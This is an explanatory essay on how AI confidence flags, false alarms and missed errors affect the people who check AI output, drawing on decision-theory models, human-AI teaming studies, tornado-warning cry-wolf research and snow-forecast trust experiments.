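Suppose an AI is wrong on a share e of its tasks, and an uncaught error costs more than a check. Without flags, the overseer accepts everything or checks everything, so each task costs her the smaller of eL and c. With perfect flags, she checks only the wrong answers, at an average cost of ec per task. The most that flags can save per task is therefore

min(eL, c) − ec.

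Richardson's formula for the saving from a perfect weather forecast is the same, with the frequency of the bad weather in place of the error rate. With c = 1, it gives these savings:

| Error rate | L = 20 | L = 200 | L = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.019 | 0.199 | 0.999 |

If the AI makes enough errors that the overseer would otherwise check everything, perfect flags save her nearly one check per task. Once the error rate e falls below c/L, where c is the effort of a check and L is the harm from an accepted error, she would accept everything without flags. The saving is then e(L − c), which shrinks in proportion to the error rate. When L is 20 times c, cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.1% reduces the saving from 0.95 to 0.019 of a check per task. The saving stays high only if the harm per error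 grows about as fast as the error rate falls.

Real checks can also miss errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error rises with the time spent looking. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to fix, and wastes 600 minutes if it gets through. Checking is then worthwhile only if the AI is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time. Above that level, an overseer who knows the error rate and checks for the ideal length of time will let errors through in 0.85% of tasks, however accurate the AI is. A more accurate AI saves her time but doesn't improve the finished work. So in this range, greater accuracy and better flags both help by reducing checking.

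The overseer also has to know roughly how accurate the AI is. In Lijo's example, an overseer who overestimates a very error-prone AI's accuracy tenfold appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once missed errors are counted. One who underestimates it tenfold loses only about seven minutes.

### The most accurate teammate

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, argue that predictable performance may be worth a slight sacrifice in accuracy. In their model, a person either accepts an AI's recommendation or solves the task without it. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses β, while solving the task costs λ in effort. A person who is right with probability a should accept the recommendation when the AI's confidence is at least

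a − λ/(1 + β).

If the person is always right, this is the cost-loss rule again. A mistake turns a gain of 1 into a loss of β, a difference of 1 + β, so the person should take over when the chance of a mistake exceeds λ/(1 + β). With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, that threshold is 25%.

Developers usually train an AI to do well across all cases, but its accuracy on low-confidence recommendations is wasted if the person overseeing it ignores them. Bansal and colleagues instead trained models to maximise the expected payoff of the person and AI together. On an artificial dataset built to illustrate the idea, this reduced a simple model's accuracy from 85.8% to 69.3% but raised the average payoff from its actual decisions from 0.593 to 0.654.

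The results on real data are much less encouraging. The experiments covered two types of model on each of four datasets: two on credit, one on reoffending and one on hospital deaths. The new training reduced accuracy in all eight cases and usually raised the expected payoff, but the payoff from actual right and wrong decisions fell every time. The two payoffs can diverge because the expected payoff depends on the probability the AI gives to the correct answer, so it rises if the AI becomes more confident about correct recommendations that the person would have accepted anyway.

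On one of the credit datasets, the retrained model was never confident enough for the person to accept its recommendation, so the person solved every task. The payoff was 0.5, compared with 0.575 for the original model, which was 73% accurate. Bansal and colleagues show that the most accurate model is not always the best teammate, but their training method did not find a better one on real data. An exhaustive search on simplified versions of the datasets found some models with higher actual payoffs, but the gains on real data were below 0.01.

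Raising the penalty for mistakes also shrank most of the gains in expected payoff. On the hospital data, the gain fell from 0.066 to zero as β rose from 1 to 5. Higher stakes make flags worth more only if the flags are good enough to rely on. If an AI is rarely confident enough for a high-stakes decision, the person has to do nearly all the work, just as Agent B's overseer checks everything when the flags catch 60 errors and L is above 21.25.

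No people took part in these experiments. The simulated person was rational, trusted the AI's confidence completely and was equally accurate on every task.

### Trading accuracy for discrimination

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ask a similar question but do not account for effort. In their setup, a person has their own answer to each question, sees the AI's answer and confidence, and chooses whichever answer is more likely to be right. Li and Steyvers call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity" and measure it by the area under the ROC curve (AUC).

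If an AI's confidence perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, a person can accept all the right answers and use their own for the rest. When the AI is right with probability θ and the person with probability h, their final accuracy is θ + (1 − θ)h. A person who is right 55% of the time would reach 66.25% with such an AI even if it were right on only 25% of questions. With a 66%-accurate AI whose confidence was unrelated to whether it was right, they could do no better than 66%, by accepting every answer.

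For imperfect discrimination, Li and Steyvers derive this formula:

Final accuracy = h[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)]

The first part covers questions where the person keeps their own answer, and the second covers right answers accepted from the AI. Here d is the distance between the AI's average confidence on right and wrong answers, in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and r = [logit(h) − logit(θ)]/d − d/2, where logit means log-odds. For a person who is right 55% of the time, the formula gives:

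| AI accuracy | AUC | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% |

The 55%-accurate AI with almost perfect discrimination beats three of the more accurate ones, which Li and Steyvers call an inversion. But its AUC of 0.99 is very high, and it only just beats the AI with an AUC of 0.89. If two AIs discriminate equally well, the more accurate one is still better.

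A less accurate but more predictable AI is not worth more if the person overseeing it is only guessing, because when the AI's confidence is low, they have nothing better to replace its answer with. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), which builds on this theory, adds that a person and an AI may make mistakes on the same questions, so the person's own answer is least helpful when the AI is wrong. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models people who treat an AI's evidence as independent when it overlaps with their own, and finds that a more capable AI can then make the combined decisions less accurate.

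Li and Steyvers also assume that the person knows exactly how the AI's confidence relates to its accuracy, so their results are an upper limit. Only experiments can show how close real people come to it.

### The case for putting predictability first

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes a broader case that does not depend on particular costs. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can fully verify a general-purpose AI, because it has no single task or specification to test it against.
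2. An AI can be useful without working on every input, as long as people can tell where it will work.
3. Trust, liability, control, alignment and safety all depend on anticipating when an AI will succeed or fail.
4. Developers should therefore put predictability before performance.

Full verification is almost certainly out of reach for today's general-purpose systems. There is also some evidence that people can use an unreliable AI more safely if they know its limits. In one experiment the paper describes, researchers trained a small separate model to predict when versions of GPT-3 would fail at reformatting data. By rejecting tasks with less than a 1% predicted chance of success, they avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. Accuracy rose from 55% on all tasks to 69% on those that remained, which is a large improvement, but almost a third of the remaining answers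 were still wrong.

The claim about trust, liability, control, alignment and safety is stronger for some than for others. Control and safety clearly require some predictability, because an operator can't keep a system within safe conditions without knowing what those conditions are. Liability depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm by any diligent method, and a developer might have such a method when the overseer doesn't. Alignment, as the paper describes it, requires predicting whether fulfilling a request will be good for the user, which an overseer could be unable to do even if they knew exactly which expense claims an AI gets wrong.

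Predictability need not come before performance, even if all five require it. How much accuracy to give up depends on how much work the checks take, how much harm errors do and how many errors the overseer can anticipate. In the example of the two agents, changing those numbers is enough to reverse the answer.

### Would a capable enough AI make this unnecessary?

Two AI systems with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, and one may be much more sensitive to small changes in its instructions. These differences would disappear at perfect accuracy, because an AI that was always right would also be consistent and could truthfully state 100% confidence in every answer. Some people might therefore argue that developers should just improve accuracy and let reliability follow. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept that this is correct at the limit of perfect accuracy, but reply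 that current agents are far from that limit and that researchers keep creating harder tests as AI improves.

This is a good reason to measure reliability separately, but not to give up accuracy for it. The point about harder tests also matters less to an overseer whose own work stays the same. A harder benchmark doesn't make a company's expense claims more difficult. The objection also applies well before an AI is perfect. If an uncaught error costs 20 times as much as a check, even perfect flags save less than 2% of the cost of a check per task once the AI is 99.9% accurate.

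But people may give a more accurate AI more important work, or stop reviewing its output before it takes effect. If the stakes rise as fast as the error rate falls, flags remain just as valuable. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for more autonomous agents. They argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks might be a useful assistant but unacceptable if it acts alone.

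The overseer also needs evidence that the error rate is that low. Lijo calculates that someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors to be 95% confident that an AI is wrong less than 0.85% of the time. For an error rate of 0.1%, they would have to check about 3,000 drafts.

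## Do false alarms teach people to ignore warnings?

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz set out the cry-wolf hypothesis in a 1984 book on false alarms. He argued that each false alarm makes a warning system less credible, so people who have heard several respond less to the next warning, even when the danger is real. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that many weather-safety professionals share this belief. About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, so if Breznitz was right, forecasters who warn too readily endanger the public.

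The hypothesis holds only if people notice false alarms, trust the source less as a result, and then act less often when it warns them again. But people may not notice false alarms. Trainor and colleagues point out that the National Weather Service has no means of telling the public that a warning was a false alarm, and it doesn't publicise the false alarm ratio for each area. Someone who shelters in the basement during a warning may never learn whether a tornado touched down five miles away.

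### Evidence from tornado warnings

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used a regression to study US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. With other factors held constant, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false alarm ratios. A one-standard-deviation increase in the local ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

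They also found that false alarms and lead time affected casualties by about the same amount. They concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by trading more false alarms for better detection, or the reverse. If that was still true in 2012, when forecasters seem to have raised their threshold for warning, the change may have had little effect on casualties.

Trainor and colleagues asked people what they did when they heard a warning, which casualty records don't show. They interviewed 804 people by telephone, each within a month of one of 17 severe weather events between 2008 and 2010, and compared the answers with each county's false alarm ratio over three years. Where the ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a person had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

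But the people in these counties did not seem to know how many false alarms they had received. When interviewers asked how frequent false alarms were on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"), 64.8% answered 1 or 2, although most areas had a false-alarm ratio above 50%. Once the researchers controlled for other factors, the actual ratio did not predict the perceived ratio, and the perceived ratio did not predict whether people acted. So they found a link between the actual ratio and whether people acted, but not the link through perception that Breznitz described.

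*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no link between a county's actual false-alarm ratio for tornado warnings and whether people had acted on a warning. It drew on four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States in 2016. The average respondent lived in a county where about 87% of tornado warnings in the previous five years had been false alarms, but those asked to estimate the figure put it at 39% on average. The correlation between the actual and perceived ratios was almost zero.

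This study was fairly precise, so it would probably have detected an effect as large as the 18% reduction found in the telephone interviews. Going by the standard errors that Lim and colleagues report, a ten-point rise in the county ratio could have lowered the odds of acting by at most about 3% in one pair of surveys and 6% in the other, at 95% confidence. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference from the telephone interviews.

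Surprisingly, they also found that people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly *more* likely to have acted, with the odds rising by about 0.8% for each percentage point in the perceived false alarm rate. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, cite a survey of 640 students by Jauernic and van den Broeke that found an effect of nearly the same size in the opposite direction. Acting on warnings may make people notice false alarms, which could explain the southeastern result. Someone who goes down to the basement every time has more reason to keep count of false alarms than someone who ignores the sirens.

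The middle of the chain has better support. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that people who thought their warning system was inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less, and that people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take protective action in a hypothetical warning. In an earlier talk with the same title, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2013) described an internet survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions, matched to official warning records. They found that perceptions of accuracy depended partly on the warnings and tornadoes people had experienced, and partly on their knowledge and demographic characteristics. According to Sawada and colleagues, the effect of false alarms appeared in the long-term records but not in the short-term ones.

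| Study | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Local ratio | Deaths and injuries | More casualties where the ratio was higher |
| Trainor and colleagues | County ratio | Action people recalled within a month | Less action where the ratio was higher |
| Trainor and colleagues | Perceived frequency | Action people recalled within a month | No clear link |
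| Lim and colleagues | County ratio | Action people recalled | No clear link |
| Lim and colleagues | Perceived frequency | Action people recalled | Slightly more action where people perceived more false alarms |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Perceived accuracy | What people said they would do | Less trust and less action where people thought warnings inaccurate |

### Why the studies disagree

Many people don't mean the same thing by "false alarm" as the Weather Service does. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define the term, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen as predicted, which is close to the official meaning. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have issued, such as one based on a mistaken sighting or a lie. About 7% thought of a siren test or malfunction, and 2% said tornado warnings could never be false alarms. Someone who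 counts only unjustified warnings could honestly report almost no false alarms in a county where 75% of warnings are officially false alarms.

People also count warnings that were meant for other places. *Thinking Outside the Polygon* surveyed Oklahomans after two storm systems in 2016 and found it surprisingly common for people to believe they had been warned when the warning covered somewhere else. This helps explain why perceived and official false alarm ratios are unrelated, but not why the perceived ratios are so low, since counting extra warnings should raise them.

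What people say they will do is another weak point in the evidence. In the southeastern surveys, 58% agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 44% said it would make them more critical of those warnings and 55% said they would look for more information before deciding. These answers are compatible, and they suggest that people may respond to a false alarm by checking whether the next warning is real before acting. After repeated false alarms from the siren in Carnation, a town in Washington State, one resident told Nautilus that if it sounded again she would wait to find out whether it was real. A survey that asks only whether people eventually took shelter would miss that delay, which could be dangerous when a tornado is minutes away.

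The largest problem is that places with many false alarms differ in other ways too. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) points out that local forecast accuracy is likely to vary with income, background risk and attitudes to risk, all of which can affect whether people protect themselves. A regression can adjust only for differences that researchers have measured.

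In the telephone interviews, each county's false-alarm ratio included warnings from the year of the event, and in at least two of the 17 places the event was itself a false alarm. People there may have done less because they looked outside and saw no tornado, rather than because of earlier false alarms. The statistical model did not include the severity of the storm, and with only 17 places, a few unusual ones could have strongly affected the result. The response rate was only 11%. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" about the result.

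The southeastern surveys avoid some of these problems, but they relied on people's memories of events that could have happened years earlier, and 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been a false alarm. If people respond to the difference between a false-alarm ratio of 50% and one of 80%, but not to the difference between 85% and 100%, a survey in this region would find no effect.

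Older research on other hazards mostly found no cry-wolf effect. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) cites Baker's analysis of hurricane evacuations, which found that most people who had evacuated unnecessarily would do so again. Together, the field studies make a moderate effect plausible in some places, but they don't establish one or give a reliable estimate of its size.

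### Salting the roads

Experiments can avoid the differences between places by randomly assigning people to receive more or fewer false alarms. LeClerc did this with 388 psychology students, who each played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. LeClerc and Joslyn later published the results in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015).

Each night the student saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost the company $1,000. If the student did not salt and the temperature fell to freezing, the company paid a $5,000 penalty. The student should therefore have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%, according to the cost-loss rule. After each decision the student learned the actual temperature. Students who finished with enough in the company's account won a few real dollars.

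Most of the students also received advice from a computerised aid. It advised salting whenever the chance of freezing was at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Everyone had the same weather, with 18 freezing nights. Half the students with an aid also saw the probability of freezing. A control group saw only the temperature forecast.

The compliance score in the table shows how often students followed the advice compared with how often the control group made the same choices without it. A score of 1.00 means the advice had no influence.

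| Aid's threshold | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | False alarm ratio | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 68% | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 64% | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 60% | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 53% | 1.00 |

Students followed the advice less when 68% of the warnings were false than when 64% were. This cry-wolf effect was modest, and the students may have been using good judgement. Lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% added 11 warnings, of which nine were false. Obeying those 11 would have cost $11,000 and avoided only $10,000 in penalties.

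Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% cut false alarms further, from 29 to 18, but compliance hardly changed. The meteorological researchers Roulston and Smith had suggested that forecasters could regain compliance by raising their threshold in this way, and LeClerc designed the experiment partly to test the idea. At 40%, the aid missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, and students behaved as if it weren't there. Yet their average trust rating, on a scale from 1 to 6, rose from 2.33 for the aid with the most false alarms to 2.76 for this one, which had the fewest.

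Showing the probability of freezing had a larger effect. LeClerc measured decision quality by expected cost. Students who had only the advice from the 20% aid averaged $1,050 a night, and those who had the 30% aid instead averaged $1,033, a difference that could be due to chance. Students who had the 20% aid and also saw the probability averaged $991. Someone who followed the 20% aid perfectly would have averaged $920, so showing the probability closed nearly half the gap. It also raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20.

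Seeing a probability seems to have helped students understand why a false alarm was still good advice. Advice to salt the road looks wrong if no ice forms, but a student who was also told there was a 25% chance of freezing should have expected a dry road. However, in earlier versions of the task, with a slightly higher penalty, students who saw a probability of around 20% salted less often than those who saw only a temperature, even though salting was still the better choice. Some people apparently take a low probability to mean they don't need to act.

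The students were young and had little to lose, so their behaviour may not resemble that of a family hearing a tornado siren. They were more like an AI's overseer in that they learned every morning whether the warning had been right, much as a programmer who opens a flagged file soon finds out whether it contains a bug. The first step of Breznitz's chain holds for people who get this feedback. The students also quickly gave up on advice that seemed wrong. In an earlier experiment with an aid whose warnings were false almost 60% of the time, students followed it for only three nights on average before first going against it.

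### What missed events do

The compliance score in the salting experiment combines salting when the aid advised it with not salting when it didn't. Researchers who study how people work with machines separate the two, using "compliance" for acting when an alarm sounds and "reliance" for carrying on as normal when it is silent. (This sense of reliance is narrower than accepting an AI's output.) A smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast reduces compliance, because people stop getting up to look. Reliance falls if the detector stays silent during a fire, because its owner then starts checking for smoke before bed.

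Laboratory experiments broadly support the distinction. LeClerc describes one by Getty and colleagues in which people responded more slowly to an alarm the less often it was right. Other researchers found that people match probabilities, responding to roughly the share of alarms that they expect to be true. This feels reasonable but can be worse than responding to every alarm. Suppose 30 of 100 identical-looking alarms are true, each response carries a penalty of 1, and each ignored true alarm carries a penalty of 10. Responding to every alarm gives a total penalty of 100. Responding to a random 30 gives an average of 240, made up of 30 for the responses and 210 for the 21 true alarms ignored.

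Hembach-Stunden and colleagues cite two experiments on missed events, by Chancey and colleagues and by Wiczorek and Meyer, in which people could look for more information before deciding what to do. Those who had experienced more missed events looked more often when no alarm had sounded. Researchers disagree about whether false alarms also affect what people do when no alarm sounds, and whether missed events also affect what they do when one does. Wiczorek and Meyer found that false alarms somewhat reduced people's reliance on the absence of an alarm, while Manzey and colleagues found no such effect.

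Hembach-Stunden and colleagues tested the effects of both false alarms and missed events with members of the British public. In each of ten imaginary seasons, participants received 500 points and saw a forecast of how likely extreme weather was. Forecasts of at least 60% came with a warning. Participants then stated how much they would pay for full protection against losses. For the first nine seasons, one group received accurate forecasts, one received forecasts prone to false alarms, and one received forecasts prone to missing extreme seasons. In the tenth, everyone's forecast was accurate.

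People who had seen many false alarms offered less for protection when they received a warning, as Breznitz would have expected, but their behaviour without a warning did not change. People who had experienced many missed events offered more whether or not they received a warning.

That last result is surprising because roughly 82% of the warnings given to the group prone to missed events were false, compared with 57% in the group prone to false alarms. If people had tracked the false alarm ratio, the first group should have trusted warnings least. They seem instead to have remembered being caught unprepared. The number of false alarms may also matter more than the ratio. The group prone to missed events received warnings in only about one season in six, so it experienced about one false alarm in nine seasons, compared with about four in the other group.

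All these effects were small compared with the effect of the forecast probability. People in every group still offered more when the forecast gave a higher chance of extreme weather. But those who had experienced many missed events gave less weight to the probability once they had been warned, which made them likely to overspend on warnings that came with a low probability.

The two kinds of damage can have very different consequences for someone overseeing an AI. If false alarms weaken the compliance of Agent B's overseer, she may skip some of the 150 flagged tasks and let errors through. If missed errors weaken her reliance, she may start checking the other 850 tasks as well, and the flags will no longer save her much work.

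### When false alarms are cheap to dismiss

An AI that raises many false alarms can still be the better assistant if people can dismiss them quickly. Xu, Lien and Höllerer tested this in *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2023) with 78 professional annotators, who drew boxes around faces in videos so that software could blur the faces. Misses are more serious than false alarms in this task because a face missed in a single frame can reveal someone's identity.

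One group worked without AI. A second had a "restrained" AI, which drew boxes only where it was at least 80% confident. A third had a "zealous" AI, which considered anything above 1% confidence and then removed duplicates and very brief detections. The restrained AI had high precision (a low false alarm ratio), and the zealous AI had high recall (probability of detection). On its own, the restrained AI had the better F1 score, a common average of precision and recall, with 93.4% against 90.9%.

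| | No AI | Restrained AI | Zealous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score of the AI alone | – | 93.4% | 90.9% |
| F1 score after human work | 94.5% | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| Average time per 30-second video | 1.05 hours | 0.91 hours | 0.73 hours |

Annotators with the zealous AI took 20% less time than those with the restrained one and found a significantly larger share of the faces. The zealous AI left them more false boxes to delete but fewer missing faces to add. Adding a face was harder because they had to draw a box and adjust it across many frames, whereas they could delete a false box from the whole video with two clicks.

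After two or three weeks, Xu and colleagues took the AI away and gave everyone 12 more videos. Annotators who had used the zealous AI worked as fast as those who had never had help. Those who had used the restrained AI were slower than both other groups, and found fewer faces than the former users of the zealous AI. The researchers suggest that people had grown used to the restrained AI's misses and come to accept that standard of work. If they are right, missed events can make people more careful in some cases but less careful in others, particularly when the people suffer no consequences.

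Some of the difference may not come from false alarms. The restrained AI used standard tracking software, while the researchers had designed the zealous AI's software for human reviewers after watching which mistakes wasted the most time. A cry-wolf effect was also unlikely to appear in this task, because annotators had to check every frame anyway and could judge each suggested box by looking at the image under it. Checking an AI's warning is much harder for a doctor who has to order a biopsy to dismiss it.

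The benefit of showing probabilities did not carry over easily either. In a pilot study, Xu and colleagues labelled each box "Certain" or "Uncertain", but dropped the labels because annotators found them confusing. Confidence labels may add reading without helping when people can judge a suggestion at a glance.

### Which error costs more trust?

If both false alarms and missed events reduce trust, the best threshold for warning depends on which does so more. Sawada and colleagues explored this with a computer model of a town that receives flood warnings. Each year the town's trust in the warnings changes according to what happened:

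- After a correct warning, trust rises by 0.1.
- After a false alarm or a missed flood, it falls by 0.1.
- After a year with no warning and no flood, it stays the same.

The town's preparedness, P, is the average of its trust and its memory of past floods, which fades by 2.8% in each year without damage. When a warning comes before a flood, the damage is multiplied by 0.2 to the power P. After the same correct warning, a fully prepared town (P = 1) suffers 20% of the damage, a half-prepared one about 45%, and an unprepared one all of it.

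When the researchers left trust out of the model and assumed that responding to a warning cost nothing, the best policy was to warn at the slightest risk. When they included trust, the best threshold for warning was much higher, because a false alarm still cost nothing at the time but left the town less prepared for the next flood.

They then varied how much each error reduced trust. When a false alarm reduced trust by 0.8 and a miss by only 0.1, the forecaster did best with a relatively high threshold, because one false alarm cancelled the trust gained from eight correct warnings. When the figures were swapped, a lower threshold was better. The gap between the two best thresholds grew as the forecasts became more accurate. A poor forecaster has only a narrow range of thresholds that catch most floods without constant false alarms, and has to stay within it whichever error the public minds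 more. A better forecaster has more freedom to favour the error people mind less. The choice also mattered more where floods were rare, since the forecaster had fewer chances to win trust back.

The model shows how the threshold should depend on trust, but its figures for trust are assumptions, and Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that data do not fully support them. The equal steps of 0.1 look too harsh for tornado warnings. They allow trust to hold steady only if correct warnings are at least as common as false alarms and misses combined. A service that met the US goals of 72% detection and a 71% false alarm ratio would, for every 100 tornadoes, issue 72 correct warnings, miss 28 tornadoes and raise about 176 false alarms. In the model, trust in such a service would soon fall to zero. But most of the people in the telephone interviews, who were living with similar false alarm ratios, thought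 false alarms were rare.

An AI developer could replace the assumptions with measurements, because software can record what its users do. The developer would need to measure how much less often overseers open a flagged item after a false alarm, and how many more unflagged items they check after finding a miss.

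## Does a changed forecast cost more trust than a wrong one?

Forecasters often start predicting a major storm days ahead, and their forecasts usually become more accurate as it approaches. They have to decide whether to publish each change. A revision should make the forecast more accurate, but many fear that it will confuse people and make the source look unreliable. According to Burgeno's *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust* (2022), guidance from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US Weather Service's parent agency, treats consistent forecasts as good practice.

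In October 2016, forecasters in Washington State warned on a Wednesday that historic and destructive winds would arrive that Saturday. *The mid-October windstorm in the Pacific Northwest*, a NOAA article, reports that the storm cut power to thousands. It was strong, but smaller and farther offshore than expected. Mass (2016), in *A Deeper Look at Saturday's Storm*, put the error in the forecast track at about 60 miles. Gusts over Seattle mostly reached 30 to 40 mph instead of the forecast 40 to 60, and many people complained.

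*The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020) uses this storm as an example of forecasters putting consistency first. According to the paper, extreme winds were clearly becoming less likely by late Friday, but forecasters did not immediately lower the public forecast.

Forecasters may have held back a revision on Friday, but they could not yet have known how large it needed to be. Cliff Mass, an atmospheric scientist who had warned of a possible historic storm, wrote on Saturday morning in *Today's Major Storm* (2016) that the forecast was difficult because an error of 25 miles in the track could greatly change Seattle's winds. He did not report until that afternoon, in *The Storm Reveals Itself* (2016), that the storm was much weaker than forecast and 50 to 75 km farther out. He told Cascade PBS (2016) that a radar on the Oregon coast would have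 let forecasters withdraw the storm forecast a few hours into Saturday. Mass also told GeekWire that he and others had failed to communicate how uncertain the forecast was.

### Snow days

Burgeno and Joslyn ran three experiments to compare the trust lost by changing a forecast with the trust lost by getting it wrong. Psychology students advised schools on whether to close on Wednesday because of snow. The students were supposed to recommend closing if they expected six inches or more. They saw one forecast on Monday and another on Tuesday, gave their advice, and then learned how much snow had fallen.

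Each student started with 120 points and made 24 decisions. Students lost 2 points for closing a school and 6 for leaving it open in six or more inches of snow. They earned a dollar for every 4 points they had left above 72, the total they would have reached by closing every time. They rated their trust in the forecasts from 1 to 6, before and after learning the outcome.

In half the trials that Burgeno and Joslyn analysed, Tuesday's forecast was the same as Monday's. In the rest it was revised, which they call inconsistency. Within each group, Tuesday's forecast was exactly right half the time and two inches out the other half. Every error put the forecast on the wrong side of the six-inch line, so a student who followed it would make the wrong decision.

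In the first experiment, with 363 participants, average trust after the outcome was 3.21 for unchanged forecasts and 3.07 for revised ones. It was 3.35 for accurate forecasts and 2.93 for inaccurate ones. In Cohen's d, which measures a difference relative to how much ratings vary, the effect was 0.24 for revision and 0.79 for error. The other two experiments gave a similar pattern:

| Experiment | Participants | Unchanged / revised | Right / wrong | Revised and right | Unchanged and wrong |
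|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | 3.21 / 3.07 | 3.35 / 2.93 | 3.25 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 162 | 3.32 / 3.12 | 3.42 / 3.03 | 3.29 | 3.10 |
| 3 | 158 | 3.40 / 3.05 | 3.45 / 3.00 | 3.21 | 3.11 |

But in the first experiment, the errors were all two inches, while the revisions averaged 1.5 inches and only half of them crossed the six-inch line. The second experiment made every revision two inches, though still only half crossed the line. In the third, they all did. As the revisions became more like the errors, the amount by which they reduced trust rose from 0.14 points to 0.20 and then 0.35, while the reduction from an error stayed around 0.4. The third experiment may understate how much errors reduce trust, because in half of its inaccurate trials Monday's forecast had been right before Tuesday's changed it. Even so, a revision seems to reduce trust nearly as much as an error when it is just as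 large and matters just as much to the decision.

The last two columns are closer to the choice a forecaster faces when new data arrive, such as whether to revise from four inches of snow to six or stay at four. The trials for this comparison used the same snowfall figures in all three experiments, so the unequal revisions don't affect it directly. People trusted a correct revised forecast more than a wrong unchanged one each time, by 0.29, 0.19 and 0.10 points. The last difference was not statistically significant, but 158 people were too few to detect such a small effect reliably. Across all 683 participants, the advantage for changing is real but small, averaging about 0.2 points on a six-point scale.

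### What the students did with a revision

The students treated Tuesday's forecast as a replacement for Monday's, although nobody told them it used newer data. In the first experiment, each extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised their own estimate by 0.83 inches, compared with 0.11 for an extra inch in Monday's.

Participants also took a revision as a sign of uncertainty. When the forecast had changed, they gave a slightly wider range of snowfall amounts that wouldn't surprise them (3.53 inches, compared with 3.35 when it hadn't). In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was four inches, they closed the school 23% of the time if the forecast had changed and 9% of the time if it hadn't.

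This caution helped, oddly, because in the trials analysed six or more inches fell half the time whether Tuesday's forecast was for four inches or seven. Forecasts in this range, where they mattered most, did not help predict whether six inches would fall, so average trust of about 3 out of 6 seems too high.

That design keeps accuracy equal for sources that revise and sources that don't. This makes the comparison clean but leaves out the main drawback of refusing to revise, which is that a real forecaster who ignores new data will be wrong more often. The experiments also provide little evidence about reputation. Each fictional weather service gave six forecasts in a row, and trust in it hardly ever changed measurably over the six.

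Burgeno and Joslyn advise forecasters not to sacrifice accuracy for consistency. Their results support this, mainly because they found no case in which people preferred a forecaster who stuck to a wrong answer. They leave open whether people tolerate changes in advice as readily as changes in a forecast, and cite a survey after Hurricane Katrina that linked conflicting evacuation orders to some people's failure to leave. But Burgeno also gives an example of the risk of keeping old advice. In April 2020, the World Health Organization still advised that the general public did not need masks, despite emerging evidence, which opened it to later criticism for both inaccuracy and inconsistency.

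### Adding a probability

In *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust* (2023), Burgeno and Joslyn used more realistic forecasts. They adapted 130 pairs from records of a snowstorm in the eastern United States in February 2017. Half of the 398 participants saw only the expected snowfall, and the other half also saw the probability of six or more inches.

Revisions slightly increased trust. The researchers had expected them to reduce it, and probabilities to soften the loss. Each inch of revision lowered the odds of a worse trust rating by about 8%, while each inch of error raised them by about 15%. When people saw probabilities, each inch of revision lowered the odds by about 10%, compared with 4% without them, and each inch of error raised the odds by about 13%, compared with 17%. People who saw probabilities also made slightly better decisions.

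Most of the revisions in this storm were upward, and after 72% of the upward ones even more snow fell than the new forecast had predicted. A student who saw the forecast rise from four inches to eight, and then saw ten inches fall, had good reason to think the change was wise, so the results don't show that people like revisions. Also, only about a third of the revisions crossed the six-inch line, and larger revisions tended to come when heavy snow was very likely, which made the decision easy. The two papers leave it unclear whether a revision raises or lowers trust on balance, but errors lower trust in both.

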